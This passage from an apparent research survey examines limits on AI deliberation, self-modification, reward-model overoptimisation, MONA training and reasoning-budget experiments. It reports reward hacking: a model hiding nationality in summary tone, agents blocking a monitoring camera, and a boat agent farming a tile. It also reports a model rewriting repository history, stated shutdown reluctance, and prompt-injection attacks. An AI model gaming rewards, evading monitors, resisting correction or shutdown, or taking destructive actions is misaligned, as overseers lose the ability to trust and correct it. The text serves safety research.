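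The obvious remedy is to count its successors' thinking as the agent's own. GreaterWrong's entry proposes a similar rule, under which building a second, unrestrained AI would count as optimising too hard even if it took little effort. Building an equally mild one could be acceptable. Kinniment doubts that such a rule would be easy to define. It would have to cover thinking that the agent delegates, but not all the thinking that people later do because of its actions. If human thinking counted against the agent, it might try to make people think less.

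Kinniment replies that even a badly defined penalty on deliberation might give some protection against delegation. Until the agent delegates, its own thinking is still penalized, so it tends to take the first good enough action it finds. Delegating would score extremely well, but an agent that stops early may never think of it. This protection is strongest when thinking is heavily penalized and the agent has many acceptable actions that don't involve delegating.

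The agent keeps its limit only if it avoids escaping at every step, so the risk builds up, as it does with a quantilizer's repeated choices. If 1% of the actions it would accept are escapes from the limit, the chance of escape is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 steps and above 99% over 500. To keep the total risk over 100 steps below 1%, the chance at each step would have to be about one in 10,000. Kinniment points out that if the chance per step stays constant, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually. Designers would need to make escapes extremely rare, limit the number of steps, or add some other safeguard.

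The chance that the agent escapes the penalty may not stay constant. If it escapes part of the penalty, it will search longer at the next step and be more likely to find a way to escape the rest. In the ticket example, cutting the fee to a quarter doubles the average length of the search, which would raise a 1% chance of escape to 2%. Kinniment warns that, because of this feedback, a small change in the strength of the penalty or in the rewards the agent sees could cause a sudden change from mild behaviour to full maximising. Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version of the proposal to produce stable mildness in actual agents, and presents the proposal as a direction for research.

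### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied self-modification in agents that choose perfectly. At each step, an agent takes an action and also selects the program, or the utility function, that will choose its next action. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives full marks for everything. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

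- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command, and from then on may care only about preventing anyone from undoing the change.
- An ignorant agent assumes that its current program will keep choosing its moves whatever it changes. It is indifferent to the command and might damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent predicts how its changed self would play and judges those games by its current utility function. It leaves the command alone, because its changed self would win fewer games.

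Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself into versions that still choose optimally by its original utility function. This holds even if the agent can make any change to itself at any time. It may still rewrite itself for other reasons, for example to run faster.

The theorem gives less support to the proposal to penalize thinking than it might seem to. It assumes that utility depends on the agent's actions in the world and its observations, not on which program it runs. A penalty for thinking breaks this assumption, because two programs can take the same actions after very different amounts of computation. The theorem also requires an agent that always finds the best action, and a limit on deliberation prevents that.

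Goal preservation has a drawback too. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function. An agent that kept its penalty on thinking in order to preserve its goals would therefore also resist designers who found the penalty too low and wanted to raise it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to extend a related theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. The theorem covers agents that judge each action by the beliefs they started with, whatever they have observed since. Such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if it is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No agent with limited deliberation meets this condition. Even an agent that did could still make changes to which it is indifferent, which is how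 a satisficer can become a maximiser.

### How small errors can grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues when the agent is slightly imperfect. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or give too little weight to the future.

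Of the four flaws, only imperfect optimisation makes self-modification worse than no self-modification. An agent that optimises perfectly but has one of the other three flaws can lose some value. The most it can lose doesn't grow over time, because it never changes into a version that it judges to be worse. An agent that optimises imperfectly may accept a slightly worse version of itself, and that version may then accept another slightly worse one.

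The size of the possible loss depends on discounting. Suppose that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. An agent's total utility from any point on is then at most 1/(1 − γ). If the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best, its expected loss at step t can be as large as

ε / γ^(t − 1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The reason is that a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t − 1) times as much at the start. A change that would be disastrous later can therefore look like a tiny error when the agent makes it.

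For example, let γ be 0.9, so that the maximum is 10, and let ε be 0.01, or 0.1% of the maximum. The agent could do its job perfectly for 66 steps and then hand over to a version that never does anything useful again. At the start, it would value everything after step 66 at less than 0.01, so this plan is within the permitted error. But people who still depend on the agent at step 67 would get nothing useful from it. Tětek and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the bound is nearly exact.

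The decline is faster when the agent discounts more heavily. With γ at 0.99 and an error that is again 0.1% of the maximum, the same collapse takes about 690 steps instead of 66. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers might add discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Those designers would still care about later steps, and limiting the agent's deliberation would have made its self-modifications more dangerous.

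These results are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They do not claim that every such agent will decline this badly. Their theorem measures lost value, which can result from an agent becoming idle as well as from one becoming destructive, and an idle agent is less of a threat. The reassuring result for agents with the wrong utility function is also narrow, because it requires the error to be small in every situation. The flawed objectives that motivate limits on deliberation may be badly wrong in a few situations.

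### Limited thinking about self-modification

Most limits on deliberation make an agent choose its actions imperfectly, which is the one imperfection that can grow when an agent rewrites itself. A satisficer may settle for less than the best, a quantilizer usually does so by design, and a capped search may end before it finds the best plan. An agent that weighs the benefit of more thinking against the resources it uses could in theory choose perfectly by that measure, but only if it also decides perfectly when to stop thinking, which is usually too hard to calculate. If any of these agents can rewrite itself, it will judge the rewrite with the same limited deliberation it uses for ordinary tasks. A cap that makes it less likely to find a harmful plan also makes it less likely to notice that a new version of itself is faulty.

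Letting the agent think for longer about changes to itself may not help it keep the limit. Removing the limit may be the change that scores best, and the agent would have the most time to search where its designers least want it to. Telling the agent about its own imperfection may not help either. Tětek and colleagues observe that its reasoning about the imperfection would be subject to the same errors, and they leave open whether a better model of self-knowledge would make an agent more reluctant to change itself.

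The alternative is to prevent the agent from modifying itself or launching other agents without approval. This restricts the agent's actions rather than its thinking time, and it removes the worst case's assumption of unlimited self-modification. The restriction would also have to block indirect routes, such as exploiting a bug or persuading an operator to make the change. Tětek and colleagues warn that a capable agent with enough time could make extensive use of even weak indirect routes, and Everitt and colleagues expect it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding one.

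## Experiments that pursue an imperfect score harder

A limit that an agent keeps is useful only if it improves results. The proofs about flawed objectives show that whether it does depends on how the proxy goes wrong, which researchers can measure for a particular proxy. The simplest experiments keep the language model and its scorer fixed, vary only the number of candidates in each set, and evaluate the top-scoring candidate from each set with a better measure of quality.

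### A stand-in for the true objective

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that much later work builds on. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised harder and harder against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

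They measured the strength of the search by the KL divergence between the selected responses and the base model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n sampling this has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. For n = 100 it is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. The formula follows from how selection changes each response's probability. If a fraction u of responses score lower on the proxy than a given response, best-of-n makes that response n × u^(n − 1) times as likely as in a single draw. With n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, while one at the 95th becomes less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected responses.

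If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to the base model's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because a long search finds responses unlike any that the proxy saw in training.

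Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of selecting among its responses. It gave a similar rise and fall but moved much further from the base model to get the same effect, so a limit in nats that suits one method may be wrong for the other. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any distance and acted much like stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of true quality.

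Because the gold model is itself a model, these experiments leave out any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Four ways the true reward can move

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that curves like these have at most one turning point. Their theorem covers best-of-n and similar methods, with any true reward that has upper and lower limits. Under the theorem, as the search gets stronger, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. A cap has a different effect in each of these four cases.

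The table gives the average true reward for an example of each case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise-and-fall example comes from Khalaf and colleagues, and its best responses are at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy score. The fall-and-rise example is the same curve upside down. In the other two, true reward rises or falls evenly with the proxy percentile.

| Case | n = 1 | n = 12 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Effect of a cap |
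|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Any cap lowers quality |
| Rise then fall | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | A cap of 12 or 13 is best |
| Fall then rise | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.97 | A moderate cap can be the worst choice |
| Immediate decline | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | The best cap is 1, which means no selection |

Even in the rise-then-fall case, a cap can be too tight. Taking the first response gives 0.19, which is worse than searching through 100. In the fall-then-rise case, an agent should take the first response unless it can search through more than 156, in which case it should search through as many as it can.

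A short search may not show whether results improve steadily or improve and then get worse, because the two cases differ at the very highest-scoring responses, which a short search rarely finds.

However, the theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose that responses have a true reward of 1 if they are in the bottom half of the proxy ranking or between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.95^n. It falls from 0.55 at n = 1 to 0.24 at n = 4, rises to 0.90 at n = 100, and falls again to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The proof fails in such cases because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. Without evidence of that, designers who see quality recover as n grows can't assume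 it will keep rising.

Khalaf and colleagues found several of these shapes in trained reward models. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, sometimes with random errors in a quarter of the labels. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced with label errors and with less training data. With some proxies, the true reward fell from the first extra candidate. With others, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium searches and then suddenly rose.

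### Finding the stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for setting the cap, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n that solves

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n − 1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward of a response at percentile u. The left-hand side is the rate at which average true reward changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones, because a larger n makes low-scoring responses less likely and high-scoring ones more likely. At n = 12 it changes sign at the 92nd percentile. The search should stop when the true reward gained above that point no longer exceeds the true reward lost below it. In the rise-then-fall example the solution is about 12.5.

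HedgeTune needs true scores because the proxy score rises both before and after the peak, so it can't show where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, with true scores from a capable language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Either one must be reliable on the unusual responses that the proxy scores too highly. The sample must also include enough of these responses, but a sample of 1,000 has only ten in the top 1%.

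The equation also holds at the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises, so designers need to check that they have found a peak. HedgeTune maximises the average true reward estimated from a sample, so a disastrous kind of response that is too rare to appear in the sample has no effect on the cap it recommends.

Designers can also weaken the selection instead of reducing the number of candidates. Soft best-of-n generates n responses and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post and made the proxy rank the top few percent in reverse order. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen amount of randomness achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached around 50. Choosing the amount of randomness also requires true scores.

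### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach changes the score so that a long search does less damage. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, published in April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, so the researchers subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. Training this penalty, which they call caution, requires no true scores.

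They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with known answers, drawing n responses to each, with n as high as 512. The small network had trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
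| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Yu, Wu and Block say accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n, but in their own figures it still falls by 1.5 points after the peak. Caution greatly reduces the decline but doesn't remove it, and on BigBench-Hard accuracy still falls by 7.5 points in a long search with the combined score. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining the two scores.

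In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though the answer ignored the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from the penalty favoring answers in the expected format.

Like a quantilizer, caution also counts against good answers that are unusual, which matters more for research problems than for school mathematics.

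### Does a better scorer make a cap unnecessary?

Improving the scorer can move the peak a long way. Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 12, and a better proxy halves β in Gao and colleagues' formula while leaving α unchanged. The new peak is twice as high and lies at four times the KL divergence, at an n of about 1,400. Another improvement of the same size would put the peak far beyond any number of responses a developer would pay for, so a cap at the peak would have no practical effect on best-of-n. The cap could still matter for reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the base model.

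Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data raised the peak and made the later fall less steep. These improvements were gradual, and the fall never disappeared. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. Yu, Wu and Block saw accuracy rise and then fall with all the reward models they compared on GSM8K, including two from 2025, although these were small.

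If a scorer is always right, there is no quality reason to limit how long an agent searches for a high-scoring response. Checking a number against a known answer comes close to this. For most open-ended tasks, designers can only compare the scorer with a better scorer. Even if the two match well, both may score the responses a very long search would find differently than people would.

The best cap may change less when the model generating the responses improves. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that the same cap would suit a much more capable model.

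### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Best-of-n scores one finished response at a time, but an agent that acts over several steps can use an early step to make a later one easier to exploit. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) describes a way to remove the incentive to learn this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a later step also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA, each step receives only its own immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the step to be. Foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from the rewards of later steps. The method limits planning in the training process, but the trained agent can still deliberate at any length.

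Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both the same rewards.

- In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
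- In a loan task, the model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
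- In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data Farquhar and colleagues released for the grid world. With ordinary training, a neural network blocked the camera and exploited the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

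Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid world. With accurate approval scores, the shortest horizon produced the intended behaviour and longer ones led to the exploit. With noisy approval, agents with a very short horizon often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon could still give good results without the exploit. A longer horizon doesn't always raise the reward. In a small decision problem they describe, looking two steps ahead instead of one changes the agent's reward from 91 to −91.

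MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on what a separate, fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the exploit returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected test answers, so designers must make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

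The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose early steps look unpromising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer, because judging a step is easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the step, the agent does at least as well on the measured reward as one that copies the expert. In 2025 they thought the systems of the time didn't need to accept MONA's drawback, and recommended better monitoring first.

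Heath's own experiments suggest that the loss in performance may be larger when the overseer is a trained model. Simple classifiers replaced the exact approval scores, and in the best run the agent never exploited the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the absence of exploits may reflect poor training more than a safe method.

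## Experiments on longer reasoning and harmful behaviour

Letting a model reason for longer changes how it arrives at a response, whereas best-of-n sampling only adds more candidates. The extra reasoning could make the response worse, if the model finds a way around a rule, or better, if it notices that a request is harmful. To find out which, researchers give a model the same prompts at several reasoning budgets and compare how often it does something harmful.

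It is difficult to set the reasoning budget precisely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason for a given number of tokens. The models wrote more when asked for more, but not in proportion. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two sizes of model at three effort settings on six tasks. The setting changed the length of the reasoning only modestly, especially on tasks where the model already reasoned briefly. The paper concludes that effort sets an upper limit, and that training determines how much of it the model uses. Sun and colleagues instead found that raising effort multiplied the computation, perhaps because their agents worked on long tasks with more room for extra steps. If a short test finds that effort makes no difference to safety, the reason may be that the model did not reason for longer.

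*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) uses budget forcing, which sets the length of the reasoning from outside the model. This controls the length better, but the model may never have reasoned that way in training.

### Models trained to exploit their scoring

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) provide the most direct test of whether training matters. They trained several versions of three small models (Llama 3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of reward hacking, in which an answer exploits the way it will be scored. Reward-hacking examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the mixture.

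They then built a monitor that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The monitor estimates how much these resemble the activations of the version trained only on reward hacking rather than those of the version trained on no reward hacking. Each model answered the same prompts directly and after about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens of reasoning.

In the Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% reward hacking, reasoning raised the monitor's estimate. The effect was weaker in Qwen, and sometimes reversed. It was also smaller in the versions trained on 50% or 90%, whose estimates were already high without reasoning. In the versions trained on no reward hacking, the estimate stayed low at every reasoning length.

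These results concern what happens inside the model, and don't show that models cheated more often when they reasoned for longer. Wilhelm and colleagues note that the signal can grow while the visible behaviour stays the same, and they describe the evidence as correlational. The monitor also used the reasoning when there was some and the answer when there was none, so the experiment compared two kinds of text. That difference can't fully explain the increase, since the same comparison found none in the models trained only on ordinary instructions.

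Sun and colleagues did observe behaviour, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up far more answers at higher effort. This is the clearest case of extra computation going into a shortcut. At extra-high effort, the model solved 77.3% of the software tasks when it could find the official solutions in the project history and 59.1% when it couldn't. Looking up a known fix is hardly a serious harm, though, and a human programmer might do the same.

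Sun and colleagues also describe a more destructive case, in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, the model checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved version of the code) that it should have kept. At lower effort, it passed the task. Each task was run only once per effort level, so the difference could be due to chance.

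An agent can also keep exploiting its reward when it reasons more. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of simple grid worlds into text. In one, the agent should drive a boat around a track and gets a reward for entering certain tiles. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile to collect the reward. On a hidden score that measured real progress, with a maximum of about 45, it got 12.66 at medium reasoning effort and 21.2 at high effort. Çağatan and Zhao call these results comparable and conclude that too little reasoning did not cause the exploit. However, the high-effort score is two-thirds higher, so extra reasoning may have helped somewhat.

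The difference between models was much larger. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which its developers trained to reason at length, completed laps and scored 48.42. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the same family, scored −9.06. Giving it the same limit of 16,000 tokens did not make up for its lack of training in long reasoning, and it scored −10.2. Even when the researchers told it to complete laps, it reached only 21.96.

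### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues mostly studied accuracy, but they also gave models 15 sets of safety questions. One set, Survival Instinct, covers how the model feels about being switched off. In one example, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model. The model must choose between "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that".

With no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in about 60% of its answers. This fell to 47% as its reasoning budget rose to 16,384 tokens. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed between 71% and 72%.

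Sonnet 4's explanations also changed with its reasoning budget. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a small budget, it discussed being switched off in practical terms, such as whether a system was still useful. With the largest budget, it wrote at length about its inner experience and described "a deep reluctance" to stop helping people, though it often added that this preference might only be simulated.

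It is unclear whether longer reasoning made the model less safe or made it less likely to repeat a standard denial. The questions measure stated opinions, and a model that says it would rather not be switched off may still do nothing to prevent it. Gema and colleagues also chose this set of questions for closer analysis because its trends were clear, while the results on most of the other sets were flat or too noisy to interpret. Several models gave worse answers about accepting changes to their goals when they reasoned than when they didn't, but reasoning for longer made little difference.

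### Noticing what a request is for

In other experiments, longer reasoning made models safer, sometimes by a large margin. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split 100 harmful requests into fragments. They scattered the fragments through text from unrelated books and asked the model to use the inserted facts to describe "the complete procedure". To refuse, a model had to put the fragments together and recognise that the result was harmful.

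The 15 models tested were safe 95% of the time on average when the full request appeared in one place, even in texts of 64,000 tokens, but the average fell to 42% when the request was in fragments. In these long texts with fragments, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b was safe 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no text surrounding the fragments, it was safe 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high.

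Fu and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, harmless requests in the same kinds of fragments, and it reconstructed at least 95% of them correctly, so the failures didn't happen because models couldn't work out the request. They then read its reasoning on the harmful requests in texts of 16,000 tokens and sorted the failures into two types.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning (characters) | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
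|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In this test, the model at low effort had enough reasoning to carry out the harmful task but usually not enough to notice that it was harmful. Fu and colleagues suggest that doing a task and judging whether it is harmful compete for the same reasoning budget. Higher effort helped most when the request was hardest to piece together, which fits this explanation.

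A higher safe rate could also mean that a model refuses more requests of every kind. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of another model with extra safety training. Both were safer on the fragmented requests, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. To show that longer reasoning improves judgement, a test must also include harmless requests at every effort level.

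In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar benefit against deliberate attacks. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems and told the models to ignore any text between two markers. An attacker could write anything there, and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

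The attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks or told the models what to expect. In a few cases the success rate first rose with more reasoning, because a model needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help with requests for harmful information, where it is often unclear what the rules allow. Attackers could word a request so that answering it wasn't clearly a violation, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't make up for a badly written one. They also devised an attack that gets the model to think less, which is a risk if its safety depends on long reasoning.

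### Honesty under pressure

Reasoning can make a model safer without producing a good argument for the safer choice. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers recorded the model's choice either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning.

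Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely in the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, and longer reasoning generally made it more likely still. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, according to earlier studies that Yuan and colleagues cite.

To find out why, the researchers removed any statement of the decision from the reasoning and had a second model predict the choice from what was left. The second model was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but 53%, no better than chance, when it was deceptive. The reasoning before a deceptive choice often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, and the choice came as a surprise.

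Deceptive choices also changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, regenerated the response or added random noise to the model's activations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal space, so a model that keeps generating text tends to end up there.

If this is right, longer reasoning works partly by returning a model to its default behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is good. All these models leaned towards honesty from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a model whose training had made deception the stable choice.

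*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied the reasoning effort of models given an instruction to pursue profit. The instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini more permissive and less likely to escalate problems, with an effect of about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment still resisted it at every effort level. The paper calls these results preliminary, with only 10 trials for each combination of conditions.

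### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A model that makes mistakes after long reasoning may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may be acting erratically. The first is the danger that motivates most proposals to limit deliberation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error models make by running them on the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

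error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance is how much its responses differ from each other. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. For a single software test that a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that fails every time has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9. High incoherence therefore means that the errors are erratic, not that they are frequent.

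Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software tasks and some of the safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which explains part of this. But when the researchers divided the responses to each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer half was still more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

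A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is confused rather than the cause of its confusion. If so, a cap on reasoning would cut off confused attempts without making them more consistent.

Erratic errors can also be reduced by using more computation, not less. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't take an action in the world several times and average the results.

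Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct. They worry that if the training objective were wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models became more capable, because other sources of error would shrink. The result therefore offers limited reassurance about flawed objectives, which are the main reason for limiting deliberation.

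### Answers that never arrive

A hard cap on reasoning can stop a model before it has given an answer, and a test may then record the missing answer as a choice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each of two agents must pick from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a small fee and give up the chance to earn a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. In the main version, the unsafe option looks the most valuable, so an agent that receives no warning has good reason to pick it.

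Malenfant reports how often agents choose the unsafe option and how often their output is valid, meaning in the format the game requires. A test of a cap would need both figures. Suppose a small reasoning model made unsafe choices 99% of the time with a cap of 4,000 tokens and 70% of the time with a cap of 32,000. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the model needed more thought to act safely. That conclusion would be less certain if the share of valid outputs also rose from 4% to 56%.

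At least 95% of the responses under the lower cap would then be invalid and still count as unsafe, probably because the model ran out of tokens before it could reply properly. Raising the cap would have increased valid outputs by 52 points and reduced unsafe choices by 29, so the whole improvement could come from letting the model finish. The extra reasoning could also have led to better choices. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing only the valid outputs wouldn't be enough either, because the few responses that finish under a tight cap are unlikely to be typical.

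Other scoring rules would bias the result the other way. Fu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if it fully carries out the harmful request, so a response cut short by a cap would normally count as safe. A developer who tested a very tight cap with that rule could conclude that it made the model safer, when the model had simply been unable to finish its responses. This bias doesn't explain Fu and colleagues' own results, since the models usually completed the harmful task at low effort.

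Çağatan and Zhao ran into the same problem before they started scoring. Qwen3-235B-Thinking could not finish its reasoning within the default limit and produced no valid action, so they raised its limit to 16,000 tokens. It then got the best score of any model they tested on the boat track, although it would have looked like the least capable under the original limit.

Researchers who cut a model's reasoning short can still get an answer by asking for one at each stopping point. Yuan and colleagues did this in one analysis by recording the model's preferred option after each sentence. They found that a model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches than with the deceptive one. This method gives a choice at every length, but that choice may differ from the one the model would make if it had planned for a short budget. At a minimum, a study that varies a cap on reasoning should report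 how many responses were complete at each setting.

### Why the direction varies

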